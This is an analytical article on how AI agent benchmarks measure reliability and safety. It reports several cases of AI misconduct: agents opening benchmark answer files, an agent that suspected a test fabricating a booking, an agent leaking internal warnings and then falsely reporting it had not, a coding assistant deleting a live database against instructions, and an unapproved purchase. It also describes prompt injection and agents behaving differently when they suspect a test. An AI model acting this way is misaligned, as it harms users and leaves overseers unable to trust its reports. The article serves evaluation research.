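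Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20% and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers only reworded a request. Newer models' confidence matched their success rate better on average. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a company needs if it wants to send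 doubtful cases to a person. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

Newer models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Severe violations became rare but did not disappear. The paper identifies unauthorised data exposure and incorrect financial transactions as the harmful kinds.

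### How closely reliability follows accuracy

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe violations. The next table shows six of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker.

| Rank by reliability | Accuracy | Reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Tasks with a violation |
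|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 2% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1% |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 11 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 3% |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 33% |

Across all 15 agents, reliability and accuracy have a correlation of 0.92, although the researchers emphasise that reliability lags behind accuracy. Most of this correlation comes from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, which an always-confident agent can improve just by being right more often. Consistency and robustness are much less correlated with accuracy, at 0.54 and 0.31. The least accurate agent has high outcome consistency because it fails at most tasks every time.

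How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how one measures it. From the last agent in the table to the first, accuracy more than quadruples while reliability rises by only a quarter. But the error rate falls by 70% and the reliability score's distance from a perfect 1 falls by 58%, which are fairly similar reductions.

These figures are a good reason to use plain averages. A benchmark average is easy to produce and to compare between models, and a large improvement in it usually comes with improvements in other respects. For example, the four most accurate agents broke a rule on 1% to 6% of tasks, compared with 33% for the least accurate.

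For any particular pair of agents, though, the more accurate one may break more rules. The second-place agent solved 79% of its tasks and broke a rule on 6%. The eleventh-place agent solved only 47% but broke a rule on 3%, and its violations were about as severe on average. It may have broken fewer rules partly because it got less far with its tasks. A company that wants to know how often an agent will break its rules has to measure that separately from accuracy.

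### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. One weaker model solved nearly every group at least once but only 18.6% of them consistently.

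For the top models, most of the drop comes from scoring answers in sets of four. If 3% of answers are wrong at random, 11% of sets contain at least one wrong answer. The stricter score is the relevant one for a job that needs every answer right, such as checking all the labels on a shipment. For a single question, the risk of a wrong answer is still 2% to 4%.

Neither score estimates how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which makes the collection harder for AI than everyday questions. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company whose agent reads only text should expect a different rate.

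### Safety rankings that contradict each other

Many benchmarks, unlike those for accuracy, were designed to measure danger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench gives an agent a target it can reach by violating ethical, legal or safety constraints. The table shows the share of unsafe results for five of the models.

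| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). For the 11 models with complete results, *W* was 0.10, no more than one would expect from random rankings (*p* = 0.94).

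This result is less reliable than it looks. InjecAgent barely distinguishes those 11 models, since no attack succeeded against ten of them and one in 50 succeeded against Grok. The AgentDojo results are also surprising, because hidden instructions succeeded in practically all of 250 attempts against three leading models that resisted every InjecAgent attack. Li and colleagues explain that capable models follow all instructions, including hidden ones, and note that the pattern is the same in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces.

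The rate of successful attacks was calculated as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If that score already counts successful attacks, the subtraction reverses AgentDojo's ranking of the models in every workplace. Recalculating agreement between the rankings from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives a *W* of 0.19 without reversing AgentDojo. With AgentDojo reversed, *W* is 0.56, which would be good evidence that the rankings agree (*p* ≈ 0.01). The direction of AgentDojo's scale therefore needs to be checked before concluding that safety benchmarks contradict each other.

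Some contradictions between benchmarks would remain in either case. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the safest models on AgentHarm but has the second-highest rate on ODCV-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick has one of the lowest rates on ODCV-Bench but by far the highest on InjecAgent. A company should look for the benchmark that most closely tests the danger its agent will face. An agent that reads emails from strangers needs to resist prompt injection, and one with a sales target needs to obey the law even when doing so makes the target harder to reach.

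### Correct work that leaks data

An agent can also do its job correctly and cause harm along the way. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks with no attacker involved. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting also contained an internal remark about suing the other company, and the agent was supposed to send that remark only to colleagues.

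Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety, and a language model checked them against a record of everything the agent did. Overall, agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria. But only 15% to 58% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, because missing a single criterion was enough to disqualify a run.

The clearest case is a task in which a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands details about the supplier, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, two models met every correctness criterion every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model met every safety criterion but slightly fewer correctness criteria, so a ranking by accuracy would have put it last.

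The institutes also accounted for the fact that an agent may seem safe because it fails early. An agent that never sends an email, for example, can't leak anything in it. When an early failure made a safety criterion untestable, Baek and colleagues left it out of the safety score. They also reported the share of criteria left out, which reached 19% for one model. Without that share, a reader couldn't tell a careful agent from one that rarely got far enough to do damage.

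### The tested model and the product

The two institutes used the same models and scenarios but built their software separately. On Singapore's six scenarios, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs with Singapore's software and 35% with Korea's. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tools, the simulated users, the automated grading or chance. A company's own software would differ from both, so the model's success rate could change again.

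More realistic environments may also reveal more failures. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 34 use simplified test environments and only one uses live systems. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools inside an isolated computer, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks even when the user's request was harmless. ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the tools, found that the safest agent failed in 24% of cases. The tasks differ too, so realism may explain only part of the gap.

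The same question arose about chatbots before the American midterm elections. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered how they answered voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports results from tests for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

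Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of their research through an API, the interface that lets other software use Claude, so some safeguards may not have been active. The testers said they had found answers from the API and the website comparable in an internal check. If so, missing safeguards do not explain the high error rate, but outsiders would need the figures from that check to judge how close the answers were.

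Testing through the API is right for a company that builds its own product on it, but a voter needs to know how the website answers. The website can also change after a test. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on the website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice.

NPR's own test shows how much the length of a conversation can matter. Its reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first, but four provided lists after two or three prompts, in which the reporters often said they were in a hurry. A benchmark with one question per conversation would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This is a fair point about how often such lists appear in use, but the refusals were still easy to overcome.

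### Agents that behave differently in a test

An agent can also score well on a benchmark by looking up the answers, but it will then do worse for a company whose tasks have no answer key. When the Princeton researchers checked their software for GAIA, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers. The names of some folders revealed which benchmark it was, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems for the latest results. They also found that a missing piece of software had lowered scores by making agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

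An agent may also act differently because it suspects a test. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which it does. The measured failure rate is then

$$\lambda_{\text{test}}=q\,\lambda_{\text{suspicious}}+(1-q)\,\lambda_{\text{unsuspecting}}$$

Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 90% of benchmark runs. It fails in 0.1% of those runs and 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate on the benchmark is 0.29%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary work, its failure rate there is 2%, about seven times as high. Repeating the same benchmark would make the 0.29% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 2%.

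Testers can look for suspicion in an agent's written reasoning and calculate the two rates separately. Baek and colleagues found such suspicion only rarely, and always in a flight-booking task with a complicated website. In one run, the site did not open, and the agent made up the reservation details and added the flights to a calendar, reasoning that it was in a test environment. In that run, the suspicion made the agent's behaviour worse. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often agents suspect a test, since they may not write their suspicion down.

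### Incidents without a denominator

Failures in real use avoid the problems of an artificial test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites three: Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's approval, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These incidents show that such failures happen, but to calculate a rate we also need to know how many tasks the agents carried out. One deleted database in 10,000 tasks would be alarming, while one in 10 billion might be a lower rate than that of human programmers.

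None of the sources above gives such a denominator for agents in use. The Singapore and Korean institutes report how many runs each percentage is based on, but all those runs were tests. Anthropic released one figure from actual use. In a sample from late September 2026, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

That figure covers questions about whom to vote for, while Claude's error rate of one in three concerns questions such as when and where to vote, which people may ask far more often. Multiplying the two would therefore be a mistake. To estimate how many voters got a wrong answer, we would need the share of conversations that ask when and where to vote or similar questions, as well as the total number of conversations.

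Incident counts also leave out failures that nobody noticed, and an agent's own reports are little help in finding them. In one of the institutes' refund tests, an agent told a customer about the company's internal warnings on the customer's account, then reported that it had not revealed them. A company that relied on its agent's reports to count incidents would have missed this one.

Public incidents therefore can't show whether models with better benchmark scores cause less harm. According to Li and colleagues, nobody has validated the agent safety benchmarks they surveyed against data on real incidents. A company can collect some of this evidence itself with the random checks described earlier for failure budgets. Suppose its agent handles 200,000 refunds a month. Staff check a random 2,000 of them and find four serious errors. That is a rate of 0.2%, or about 400 serious errors a month,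 with a 95% interval from about 110 to 1,020. If customers complained about only 12, complaints reveal roughly 3% of the errors. If the company repeats the check each time it changes models, it can see whether a better benchmark score has meant fewer serious errors in its own work.
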